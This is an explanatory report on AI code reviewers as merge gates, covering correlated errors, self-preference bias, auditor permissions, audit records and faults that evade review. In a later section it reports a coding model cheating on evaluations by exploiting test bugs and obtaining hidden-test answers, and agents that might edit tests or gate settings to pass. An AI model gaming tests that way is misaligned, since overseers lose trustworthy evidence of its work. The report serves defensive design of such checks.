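A second model from another company might catch what the team's usual auditor misses, but only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so combining two of the best models may help less than a team hopes.

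The team can't put these percentages directly into the voting formula. A gate usually either allows or refuses a merge, so two reviewers that are both wrong about a change must have given the same verdict. The team needs to know how often both are wrong about the same change, which Kim and colleagues didn't measure for code review. Still, their results make it unwise to assume that the reviewers' errors are independent.

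A model may also be biased when it reviews code it wrote. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge, and cites several studies that looked for it in specific models. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

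A team can test its own auditor for this bias. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares how many of a model's programs the judge calls correct with how many pass their tests. If the judge overcounts correct programs more for its own model than for others, the team has reason to suspect bias. Matching counts don't prove the judge is accurate, because a judge that approves five faulty programs and rejects five working ones also gets the total right.

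Selvanayagam and Ghaleb measured how often AI tools review AI-written code by searching public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026 for the signatures and accounts of known AI tools. They found about 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents, and an AI tool had reviewed 8.8% of them. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some pull requests having both kinds of review. GitHub's Copilot accounts for most of the same-product reviews. When an AI tool reviewed code written by Cursor or Claude Code, it was almost always a different product.

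Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own product's work than on other work, and OpenAI's Codex left about the same number on both. Favouritism might lead to fewer comments, so this is weak evidence against it. A small number of heavily commented pull requests explain most of the difference, and the researchers didn't match the groups by size, language or project. More comments also don't mean better reviews.

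The study compares products, not models. Two products can run the same model, so a review by a different product may not be independent. A single product can also run several models. For a better experiment, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose inserting known faults into realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one.

### Which second reviewer to choose

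**A second run** of the same model is the easiest second reviewer to add, and it can find faults that the first run missed by chance. Zeng and colleagues generated ten reviews of each pull request with Gemini 2.5 Flash and had the model merge them into one. Recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. Going by their figures, precision stayed at about 17%, so the merged review also raised many more false alarms. Merging five Flash reviews gave a slightly better F1 than one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost less. The gains shrank as the number of reviews grew. Merging keeps findings that only one run produced, whereas Golden Gate's majority rule would discard them.

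A second model family could also catch some faults that every run of the original model misses. *rig*, an open-source tool for running coding agents, lets a team write code with Claude and check it with Codex, or the reverse, and prevents the checking model from editing the files. Using a different model as the checker is a sensible precaution against self-preference, but *rig*'s documentation doesn't show how many more faults this catches. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that two strong models will still miss many of the same faults.

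**A specialist reviewer** has instructions and evidence for one kind of fault. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* introduces PRGuard, a security reviewer that looks up related code, such as similar functions that do contain the missing check. With a DeepSeek model, PRGuard blocked 22 of the 31 vulnerable pull requests, slightly fewer than CodeRabbit, but it identified the actual vulnerability in 22, while CodeRabbit did so in 16. When the vulnerability was a missing check, PRGuard identified nine and CodeRabbit identified three. PRGuard wrongly blocked 4 of 50 pull requests that contained the complete fix. Its developers also designed the benchmark, and its advantage may come more from retrieving related code than from its narrow focus. Still, a correct diagnosis is especially valuable when a coding agent will act on it.

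Reviewers who each check for a different kind of problem shouldn't decide by majority vote. An experimental *rig* feature assigns correctness, security and value to three separate reviewers and follows the majority. If only the security reviewer notices that the invoice page exposes other customers' data, the other two can outvote it. Cloudflare's rule suits specialized reviewers better, because one critical finding is enough to block the merge.

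For most teams, the best second reviewer seems to be one that specializes in the faults they fear most, built on a different model family if that costs little extra. The team should test the two reviewers together on its own code, because they may miss the same faults. Suppose each reviewer passes 20 of the same 100 changes known to be faulty. If their errors were independent, both would pass about four of them. If both pass 15, requiring two PASS verdicts lowers false acceptance only from 20% to 15%, and the team also has to deal with the second reviewer's false rejections.

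## What can an auditor verify with the tools it is allowed to use?

Two reviewers built on different models will still miss the same fault if neither can open the file that contains it. A team controls what the auditor may use through an allowlist of tools, commands, files and network addresses. *rig* gives its Claude verifier only three tools, for reading files, searching their text and finding files by name. The verifier can read all of the project's tests, but it can't run them to see whether they pass.

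### Six levels of access

Each level below includes the earlier ones, although a team could combine them differently.

An auditor with only the diff sees the changed lines and perhaps a few around them. It can check claims about the change itself, such as whether it contains a password or deletes a test, but not how the rest of the program uses the changed code. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) tested models on roughly this evidence. In a single call without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 80% of patches correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 86%. The models could also compare each patch with a known correct one, which a merge gate doesn't have. Kudum and colleagues' reviewers had no such patch, and the best was right only about 65% of the time.

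An auditor that can also read and search the repository can follow a changed function to its callers and compare new code with the project's conventions. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a human reviewer who asked for `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB` to match existing code. The diff alone wouldn't have prompted that comment. Automated reviewers in the benchmark rarely raised points about design, maintainability or documentation, and the paper suggests missing project knowledge as a likely reason. Anthropic's Code Review reads the code around the diff but doesn't build or run anything, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so it can only predict how the program behaves.

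Version history and the issue tracker show what the code used to do and what somebody asked for. On the invoice page, they might show that an ownership check existed until last week, or that the original request was to let customers see only their own invoices. *Auditor Group Workflow*, a published set of instructions for auditing several stages of an agent's work together, has the auditor list the commits that touched each shared file, which can show that a later stage overwrote an earlier one's work. The auditor also looks up every problem that earlier reviewers deferred and checks whether anyone fixed it in the current code. However, a closed ticket or a commit message is only somebody's claim about the program and may be wrong.

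Some teams could also give the auditor the coding agent's work log, which records its intermediate decisions, failed attempts and test runs. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) tested this on 339 implementations of 113 programming tasks. Reviewers found an average of 25.87% of the reference problems with the full log and 23.03% without it, and the log helped in only four of six combinations of coding agent and review tool. Four other ways of presenting and using the log raised the share of problems found by 4 to 7 percentage points. How an auditor receives the log therefore seems to matter at least as much as having it.

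An auditor that is allowed to build the program and run its tests can observe behaviour instead of predicting it. It can check that the code compiles, that the tests pass on this commit, and that a particular input gives a particular output. It can also write a new test, such as the missing ownership test for the invoice page. Behaviour that no test exercises stays unverified, and so does speed under real traffic. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) splits this work between a review agent that comments on the code and a second agent that tries out the changed behaviour.

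A live environment is a running copy of the application, usually with a browser and made-up data. It lets the auditor check what a user would see, but screenshots can mislead. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of judging whether an agent had completed a computer task. A program that read the application's stored state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model that judged from screenshots matched them on 95. Some attempts looked roughly correct on screen when they weren't. To check whether a payment went through, an auditor should therefore query the test database as well as look for a confirmation message.

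Network access lets the auditor look up outside information, such as whether a registry offers a certain version of a package or whether anyone has reported a vulnerability in it. A package can be listed in a registry and still be unsafe.

### Four claims from a coding agent

Suppose the agent adds the ownership check by changing a shared function, `load_invoice`, so that callers must also pass the customer's identity. It also adds version 4.2 of a library that produces PDF files. In its closing report, the agent makes four claims: all tests pass, it updated every caller of `load_invoice`, version 4.2 of the library exists, and the invoice page renders correctly.

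| Claim | Diff only | Repository | History and issues | Build and tests | Live environment | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Checkable | Checkable | Checkable |
| The agent updated every caller | Unverified | Mostly checkable | Mostly checkable | Mostly checkable | Mostly checkable | Mostly checkable |
| Version 4.2 exists | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Only if the machine holds a copy | Only if the machine holds a copy | Checkable |
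| The page renders correctly | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Partly checkable | Checkable | Checkable |

The auditor can never fully check the claim about callers, because a text search finds only code that mentions `load_invoice` by name. The search misses callers in repositories that the auditor can't open and code that assembles the name at runtime. The auditor can check the rendering claim only for the browsers and screen sizes it tries.

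An auditor with limited access can still disprove some claims. If the agent claims that it updated every caller, a single caller in the diff that still passes the old arguments disproves the claim, and the auditor doesn't need to search the rest of the repository. A test that imports a deleted file will fail, whatever the agent reported. An auditor that can't run the command needed to verify a claim should therefore look for contradictions before marking the claim as unverified.

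The auditor needs to check the package registry to confirm that a library version exists, because the model's memory is unreliable for this. If the version was released after the model's training ended, the auditor could reject a sound change in the belief that the version doesn't exist. It could also accept an invented version because the library's name looks familiar.

Now suppose the auditor may only read and search the repository. The team requires the claims about tests, callers in this repository, and the library, but not the one about rendering. The last column shows the verdict if the auditor finds no other problem.

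| Claim | What the auditor can do | What it should report | Verdict on this claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | It can't start the test runner | Unverified | UNVERIFIED |
| The agent updated every caller | It finds six callers by name and reads them all | True for the six callers found | PASS |
| Version 4.2 exists | It can't query the registry | Unverified | UNVERIFIED |
| The page renders correctly | It can't open a browser | Unverified, but not required | PASS, with the claim on record |

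The overall verdict is UNVERIFIED, so under the earlier decision rule the gate refuses the merge and asks for evidence.

The continuous integration service already installs the libraries and runs the tests, so the auditor can cite its results without being given more permissions, as long as they come directly from the service and belong to the commit under review. Another job could open the page and save a screenshot. This usually seems better than letting a model run the commands, because the results are repeatable and the auditor's allowlist stays short. The auditor needs to run code itself mainly to check for a possible problem that no existing test covers.

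### How a missing permission becomes a wrong verdict

An auditor that can't run the tests may accept the agent's claim that they passed. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in a model trained to judge patches by reading them. For each issue, the model chose among 26 attempts by a coding agent. It chose a working patch for 42.8% of issues when it could also read the agent's work log, and for 37.6% when it had only the patches. In one case, the model approved a faulty patch while its attention was concentrated on passages where the agent claimed to have fixed the bug and handled edge cases.

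Jain and colleagues conclude that such models can mistake an agent's confident tone for evidence. The experiment doesn't fully establish this. The log also contains real test output, which a model has good reason to rely on, and attention is only weak evidence of what caused an answer. Still, an auditor should separate what the agent claims from what a tool recorded. *rig* passes the agent's report to its verifier labelled as unverified claims, makes the diff the main evidence, and requires PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN for each criterion. *Auditor Group Workflow* tells its auditor to rerun the tests rather than trust earlier results.

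The auditor may also infer the result from reading. *Agentic Code Reasoning* reports that agents sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing its execution, despite instructions to trace it. Such assumptions can lead to an unjustified PASS or a false FAIL. Jin and Chen use the category "Imagined Runtime" for rejections in which a model predicted a crash without concrete evidence.

Agent Workflow Kit handles this problem better, but not completely. Its design reviewer takes screenshots at four screen widths if it has a browser tool and a running copy of the application. Otherwise it reviews only the code and notes this at the top of the report. A code-only review can still check the files for forbidden colours and fonts. But the report's only verdicts are PASS, NEEDS CHANGES and FAIL, so a gate that reads only the verdict treats a code-only PASS the same as one based on screenshots.

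A denied command can also look like a defect in the code. Suppose the test runner tries to write a temporary file, the sandbox blocks the write, and the runner reports 40 failures. A careless auditor would report a broken test suite as a critical finding. This is worse than an ordinary false rejection because a coding agent may respond by deleting the tests that need the file. Differences between machines have a similar effect. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. As a precaution, the auditor can run the same command on the main branch. If the same tests fail there in the same way, the change probably didn't cause the failures.

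Sometimes the auditor crashes and produces nothing. In a public issue from March 2026, Virgil (2026), in *[audit] Security, code quality, missing tests, error handling*, requested a full audit of a software project on six subjects, including security and missing tests, and asked for the severity and location of every finding. The follow-up comment reports that the log was empty and that the agent crashed before producing any output. It gives the probable cause as a sandbox permission problem with `.git`, where Git keeps its records, or `go.work`, a Go configuration file. This cause is a guess, because the empty log contains no evidence for it.

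A person noticed this failure because they were waiting for the report, but an automatic gate could easily miss it. A script that searches an empty log for critical findings would find none, so a rule of "no critical findings" would let the change merge. The gate should treat a missing report as a missing verdict, as the earlier admission rule does.

In a comment, Virgil proposes running the audit again with write access. That may well stop the crash, but the auditor probably doesn't need to write to the real repository. It could create whatever files its tools require in a disposable copy.

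### Does running code make a reviewer better?

The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI, which sells a code reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the diff. This is encouraging because, in many of the earlier tests, reducing one kind of error increased the other. But GPT-5 received both permissions together, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from running code. The paper also presents its results in charts without exact figures.

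Jin and Chen's test isolates the effect of execution better. They added a filter to the full prompt described earlier. When a model rejects a function and supplies a fix, the filter runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

| Original code | Model's fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Changes the verdict to acceptance, because the fix was unnecessary |
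| Passes | Fails | Changes the verdict to acceptance, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Goes back to the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice, then keeps the rejection if the case is still unresolved |

The next table gives averages across the five models. Jin and Chen report the false rejection averages, and the false acceptance averages are calculated from their figures for each model.

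| Benchmark | False rejection before | False rejection after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The filter removed more than half of the false rejections on every benchmark and let through only slightly more faulty code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while its false acceptance rate rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. Claude's false rejection rate before filtering was ten percentage points lower in Jin and Chen's main experiment, which used the same prompt, so part of any single result may be due to variation between runs.

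A merge gate would probably gain less from the filter. The benchmarks supply reference tests that their correct solutions should pass, so running those tests nearly determines whether a solution is correct. A project has only its own tests, and the coding agent may have written them. The filter also checks only code that the model rejected, so it can't catch a faulty change that the model accepted.

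The filter could even overturn a correct finding. Suppose the auditor reports the missing ownership check on the original invoice page and supplies a fix. The project's only test never requests another customer's invoice, so both versions pass. Unless one of the extra tests makes that request, the filter will treat the fix as unnecessary and accept the faulty page. A gate should therefore require a test that covers the alleged fault before it discards a security finding. The auditor can supply that test with the finding, and the gate can check that it fails on the submitted code and passes on the fixed version.

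Jain and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among 26 patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue, and their results suggest that running code and reading it catch different mistakes.

| How the patch was chosen | Share of issues solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with no choice | 34.4% |
| A model reads the patches and work logs | 42.8% |
| Tests, including new ones that a model writes | 43.7% |
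| Both methods together | 51.0% |
| A perfect choice | 64.4% |

Either method alone achieved about 30% of the possible improvement, and the two together achieved 55%. Two patches often passed the same number of tests, and the reading model could then break the tie. With only the project's existing tests, the combined method solved 47.4% of the tasks. These percentages don't carry over to a merge gate, because they come from small 2025 models choosing the best of several patches, while a gate has to decide whether one patch is good enough. The advantage of combining the two kinds of evidence probably does carry over.

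Later work has explored less demanding alternatives to running code. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) points out that each change may need its own environment before any test can run, while methods that only read are easier to operate but less reliable and sometimes influenced by style. *Dockerless* (2026) uses an agent that explores the repository through tools before it judges a patch but doesn't need an environment to run it in. This suits projects that are hard to build, although the agent can't confirm that a test passes.

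### What a test result leaves open

A correct change can fail a test. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

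In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that named the function differently would fail. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but only one is in the description. The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a model struggled with them, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems have no flaws, the flawed ones make up at least 16% of the full set.

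An incomplete change can also pass the tests, which is the more dangerous error for a merge gate. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Human reviewers gave inadequate test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all its tasks. A process that relied mostly on agents did so in only 4.1%, even though the agents could read the repository and run the tests.

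An auditor can write the missing tests, but it may get them wrong. For most issues in Jain and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished a good patch from a bad one. Many failed to reproduce the bug or rejected even the correct solution, often because the test itself crashed. For a small number of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed a faulty patch and failed a correct one. When the change is a bug fix, the auditor can check a new test by running it on the old code, where it should fail because the bug is still there. If the test fails on the new code, somebody still has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

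Another problem arises when the agent tries to pass the tests instead of completing the task. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

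The cheating made the evaluation almost impossible to interpret. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result is about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It notes that the wording of the task and the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in ordinary development could be quite different.

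Passing tests are weaker evidence for a merge gate when the coding agent could influence them. The tests that decide a merge should come from a source the agent can't edit, or a person should approve any changes to them. *rig* scans each change for signs of tampering. It fails the check if the change edits the gate's settings or the continuous integration files, and it gives a warning if a bug fix or new feature changes existing tests, removes their assertions or marks them to be skipped. A warning seems reasonable for test changes, since a legitimate change often has to update a test, but the auditor should then read the updated test and work out what it no longer checks.

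### Keeping the auditor separate from the code it runs

Running a project's tests means running code that the change's author may have written, which gives the author access to anything that code can reach. This risk is smaller for an auditor that only reads files, which may be a good reason for Anthropic's service to do only that.

A team that wants to run the code should do so in an isolated, disposable environment that has a time limit and contains no passwords, access keys or customer data. Network access should be off or limited to a few approved addresses. If a test needs a database, the team can provide one with made-up data. The software that posts the verdict needs a key to the hosting platform, so it should run elsewhere and receive only the finished report.

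The auditor also shouldn't be able to change what it judges. *rig* restricts its verifier's tools in the software that starts the verifier, so the restriction holds even if the model ignores its instructions. A built-in test confirms that the restriction is active for each provider. *Auditor Group Workflow* also calls its auditor read-only, but does so in a written instruction. The auditor also runs the tests, which can write files. A disposable copy lets the build write files without changing the original.

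The auditor's instructions also need protection from the change under review. Anthropic's Code Review reads a team's review file, REVIEW.md, from the main branch, never from the pull request, so a change can't rewrite the rules for its own review. If the service can't confirm that the branch is protected, it doesn't use the file. This is safe, but a team with the wrong settings could get a review without its own rules.

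Wider access also takes more time and money, and a small reasoning budget can undo some of its benefit. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much reasoning their reviewer could do on problems that people had already confirmed. With a small budget, the reviewer still caught many of the severe problems, but as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by OpenAI's coding agent than on human code. The test used only known problems, so it can't show whether a larger budget would have revealed new ones. A team that audits mainly generated code should probably be cautious about cutting the auditor's reasoning budget.

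### What the audit record should list

A verdict is hard to interpret unless the record shows what the auditor tried to check. For the change to `load_invoice`, with an auditor that can only read and search, the record might look like this:

```
commit:            the identifier of the commit the auditor read

commands run:      read the diff
                   search for "load_invoice"     6 callers found
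                   read 6 files

commands denied:   run the test suite            not on the allowlist
                   query the package registry    no network access
                   open the invoice page         no browser

claims:            all tests pass                unverified, required
                   callers here are updated      true, 6 of 6
                   version 4.2 exists            unverified, required
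                   the page renders correctly    unverified, not required

verdict:           UNVERIFIED
```

The software that enforces the allowlist should write the lists of commands, because it has an exact record of every request and every refusal. A model that writes its own list may leave out a denied command or describe a test it never ran. The auditor should write the list of claims and cite a command or a file for each claim it marks as true or false. The gate can then reject a report that marks "all tests pass" as true when the commands include no test run and the report cites no result from the continuous integration service.

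The record should include the exit code and complete output of each command that did run. *Auditor Group Workflow* has its auditor pass the test output through `tail`, which keeps only the last 50 lines. In many command shells, the exit code then comes from `tail`, so it can be zero even when tests failed. The auditor would have to notice the failure in those 50 lines.

An audit's summary should list unverified claims separately, as should its details. *Auditor Group Workflow* lets its auditor mark a requirement as "Unverifiable", but the summary table has columns only for the total and for requirements that are met, partly met, not met or superseded. If the auditor can't verify three of a project's ten requirements, a reader can tell from the table only by noticing that the other columns add up to seven.

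## Which faults can get through even when the gate works as designed?

An audit record can be complete and accurate even when the change is faulty. The record covers only the files the auditor received and the problems it was instructed to look for, so other faults can get through.

### Files the auditor never sees

Before any reviewer reads a diff, Cloudflare filters out lock files (which record the exact version of every library a project uses), minified code (which a tool has compressed for browsers), source maps and copies of outside libraries. It also removes files whose first few lines contain a marker of generated code. Cloudflare exempts database migrations, the scripts that change a database's structure, because tools often mark them as generated even though they need a review.

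The filter hides thousands of lines that reviewers could do little with, but many of the hidden files still affect what users run. When the coding agent adds version 4.2 of the PDF library to the invoice page, the visible diff might gain one line, while the lock file, which no reviewer sees, might gain forty entries for the other libraries it needs.

One of the markers Cloudflare gives as an example is `/* eslint-disable */`, a comment that turns off the JavaScript linter ESLint. Code generators often write it, but so do developers and coding agents who want to silence warnings. If the filter works as Cloudflare describes, neither the linter nor the model reviewers will check a handwritten file that starts with this comment. It would be safer to skip a file only if the continuous integration service can regenerate it with identical content.

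Other reviewers leave out different files. GitHub says Copilot skips log files, SVG images and dependency files, including `package.json`. Developers edit that file by hand, and it can contain commands that run when somebody installs the project. Administrators can also hide confidential files from Copilot, which then doesn't review them, according to GitHub's page on content exclusion. CodeRabbit recommends filtering out lock files, binaries and generated code.

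Anthropic lets a team write its own rules in REVIEW.md for what the reviewer skips, and suggests "machine-authored branches" as one thing to skip. That presumably suits a bot that only updates library versions. If a team's coding agent works on branches that match the same rule, the team could accidentally exempt most of its new code from review. For files that need some review, Anthropic suggests limiting what the reviewer reports instead, for example to severe problems that it is nearly certain about.

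### Small changes, fewer reviewers

Cloudflare also decides how many reviewers a change gets, mostly by its size.

| Tier | Which changes | Who reviews them | Reviews in 30 days | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in up to 20 files | The coordinator and one general reviewer | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in up to 20 files | Four agents, including code quality and documentation | 27,558 | $0.67 |
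| Full | Anything larger, or any change to a security-sensitive file | All the specialists, including security | 78,611 | $1.68 |

About 40% of the reviews were not full reviews. A file counts as security-sensitive if its path contains `auth/` or `crypto/`, or seems even remotely related to security.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. The company's reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have broken authentication for a production service. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said they wouldn't have caught it on their own.

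Cloudflare's rule would send that line to every specialist if it sat in a folder called `auth/`. In a general settings file, it would get only one general reviewer and a coordinator running on a cheaper model. They might still catch it, since a dangerous line doesn't necessarily need seven reviewers, and Anthropic's service also gives trivial changes only a lightweight pass. But the number of lines is a poor guide to how much harm a change can do. Deleting the invoice page's ownership check might change only two lines in a folder called `billing/`, so it would probably fall in the trivial tier.

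Anthropic's figures also suggest that small changes aren't safer per line than large ones. Its reviewer reported an average of 0.5 issues on pull requests under 50 lines and 7.5 on those over 1,000 lines. That is more than 10 issues per thousand changed lines in the small ones and fewer than 7.5 in the large ones. The reviewer may check long diffs less thoroughly, which would explain part of the difference, and not every reported issue is a real fault.

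Other checks have to cover whatever the filter and the tiers leave out:

| What gets little or no audit | What could go wrong | Check that could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock files | A new library brings in another with a known vulnerability | A vulnerability scan of the lock file, and a person's approval for new libraries |
| Minified code and copied libraries | Somebody edits the copy and not the source | A job that rebuilds or downloads the file again and compares the two |
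| Generated files | Somebody edits the output by hand | A job that generates the file again and compares the two |
| Small changes outside security-related folders | The agent deletes the ownership check | A test that requests another customer's invoice, and a longer list of sensitive folders |
| Confidential files | Any fault at all | A human reviewer with access |

### Problems that the instructions exclude

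Cloudflare's security reviewer has a "What NOT to Flag" list, which contains the three exclusions described earlier (unlikely preconditions, extra defences and unaffected old code) and suggestions to use a different library. The first three depend on judgements that can be wrong. For example, if invoice numbers are long random strings, the missing ownership check matters only if an attacker gets a customer's link. A reviewer might judge that unlikely, but it stops being unlikely once customers forward the links by email. Similarly, a second defence is unnecessary only if the first one works, which the reviewer may be unable to confirm.

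Excluding old code can also hide serious bugs. When a contributor to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, reworked its encryption code, Anthropic's reviewer found an older bug in the code next to the change that wiped the stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. Anthropic's service labels such findings "pre-existing", so a team can see them without holding up an author who didn't cause them. This seems better than telling the reviewer not to report them.

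At Cloudflare, the coordinator then removes more findings, including any that contradict the project's conventions. The average review ends with about 1.2 findings, a number Cloudflare keeps low on purpose.

This trades recall for precision. Suppose a reviewer has 100 suspicions and 20 of them are real faults. If it reports everything, its recall on those faults is 100% and its precision is 20%. If it reports only its 25 strongest suspicions and 15 of those are real, precision rises to 60%, but recall falls to 75%. Developers read a quarter as many comments, and five real faults go unreported.

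Anthropic instead chose a setting with very high recall, according to O'Reilly's report of a talk by Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code. Her team picked it after plotting the share of bugs caught against the number of agents and the breadth of the review. The reviews take about 20 minutes on average, while Cloudflare's median is under four. Anthropic also depends more on recall, because on most of its pull requests the human reviewer skims for design problems and assumes that the code works, so they probably won't be looking for a functional bug that the model missed.

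A reviewer that reports few faults may be missing some. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-round code reviews, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 made cautious predictions and had consistently low recall, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 balanced precision and recall better. Jin and Chen found that stricter prompts made GPT-4o accept faulty code less often but reject sound code far more often. They advise teams to choose a prompt according to which error would do them more harm.

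A gate can also let through problems that the auditor did report. Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* describes the company's Codex, a set of more than 60 documents with rules for its code. The reviewer flags violations as soon as Cloudflare approves a document, but they can't hold up a merge until the company separately moves the document to "enforced", which gives teams time to adapt. Even then, only violations of rules worded as MUST can hold up a merge. Of roughly 230,000 violations, many of them probably minor, almost 16,000 (about 7%) led the reviewer to withhold its approval.

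### Faults with no sign in the change

A fault can get through when the requirement itself is wrong, because the auditor has no correct requirement to compare the code with. Suppose the request for the invoice page says that customers can download their own invoices. The customers are companies, and the agent lets every employee download their company's invoices. But the sales team had promised that only finance staff could see them, and nobody wrote that down. The code matches the request, the ownership check works and the tests pass.

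Many changes by coding agents are rejected for reasons outside the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests from coding agents by why they were rejected. Failed builds or tests accounted for 99 of them. The most common pattern was reviewer abandonment. Among the requests that somebody had reviewed, duplicates and large or unwanted features were among the main reasons for rejection. A duplicate can be flawless code, and an auditor that reads only the diff can't detect that somebody else has already done the work.

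Anthropic's course on pull request review has the human reviewer judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. Cloudflare also tries to catch design mistakes before anyone writes code. According to Reimann, a separate agent has checked almost 600 technical designs against the Codex since the beginning of May 2026, and it rated 6% of its findings critical and 65% major. Design mistakes are easy to fix at this stage because only a document has to change, but a design can follow every standard and still be the wrong thing to build.

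Cloudflare says its AI code reviewers don't replace human review, at least with today's models, and lists four areas where they regularly struggle. The first is architecture. The reviewers see the diff and the surrounding code, but not why engineers designed the system as they did or whether a change takes it in the right direction.

A change might also break other programs by altering an API contract, the agreed form in which programs exchange requests and answers. If three programs rely on that contract, Cloudflare's reviewer can flag the alteration but can't confirm that somebody has updated all three.

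Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such fault, a bug in Claude Code that got past several human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug came from a change released on 26 March 2026 to reduce the work of resuming a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier edits. The bug involved Claude Code, Anthropic's API and the handling of the model's reasoning, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

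Anthropic later reran its reviewer on the pull requests responsible. With access to all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, so access wasn't enough without a capable model. The test was easier than daily use because Anthropic already knew which pull requests to examine. It also doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 would find the bug or how many false alarms the extra repositories would cause. Anthropic now plans to let its reviewer read additional repositories.

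Timing bugs are Cloudflare's third area. Suppose the invoice system gives each new invoice the next free number. If two requests arrive at the same moment, both may read 1041 as the last number and create invoice 1042. The code looks correct when read from top to bottom, and a test that makes one request at a time will always pass. A reviewer may notice a missing lock, but Cloudflare says the reviewer can't find every way a system might deadlock, with two operations each waiting for the other to finish. A test that sends many requests at once is more likely to catch the invoice bug, and a database rule that forbids duplicate invoice numbers would stop it even if everyone missed it.

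The last area is the cost of very large changes, such as Cloudflare's example of a change to 500 files. Cloudflare's system warns when the coordinator's prompt fills more than half of the estimated context window. A warning doesn't make the audit more thorough, so a team should still ask the author to split the change.

### Changes that do harm only together

Splitting a change can also let a fault through. Suppose the invoice page checks who owns each invoice, and the shared database library also restricts every query to the logged-in customer. One agent removes the page's check because the library already restricts the queries. On the same day, another agent removes the library's restriction because every page has its own check. Each auditor sees the other defence in place on the main branch and returns a PASS, so both changes are merged and neither defence is left.

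Anthropic had a similar problem with an instruction written in plain English. On 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) to shorten its answers. Combined with other changes to the prompt, the line made Claude worse at coding. Anthropic found this only after it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It removed the line on 20 April. An auditor could hardly have predicted the effect from the diff, which would have shown a reasonable request for brevity.

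Coding agents can make such combinations more likely by splitting their work across pull requests. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup whose agents often built a change as a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each one starts from the previous one's branch. An auditor that reads one diff at a time sees only part of such a change. The startup's merge script handled approved pull requests one at a time, updating each branch and waiting for the tests to pass again. Rerunning the tests catches a harmful combination if a test covers it.

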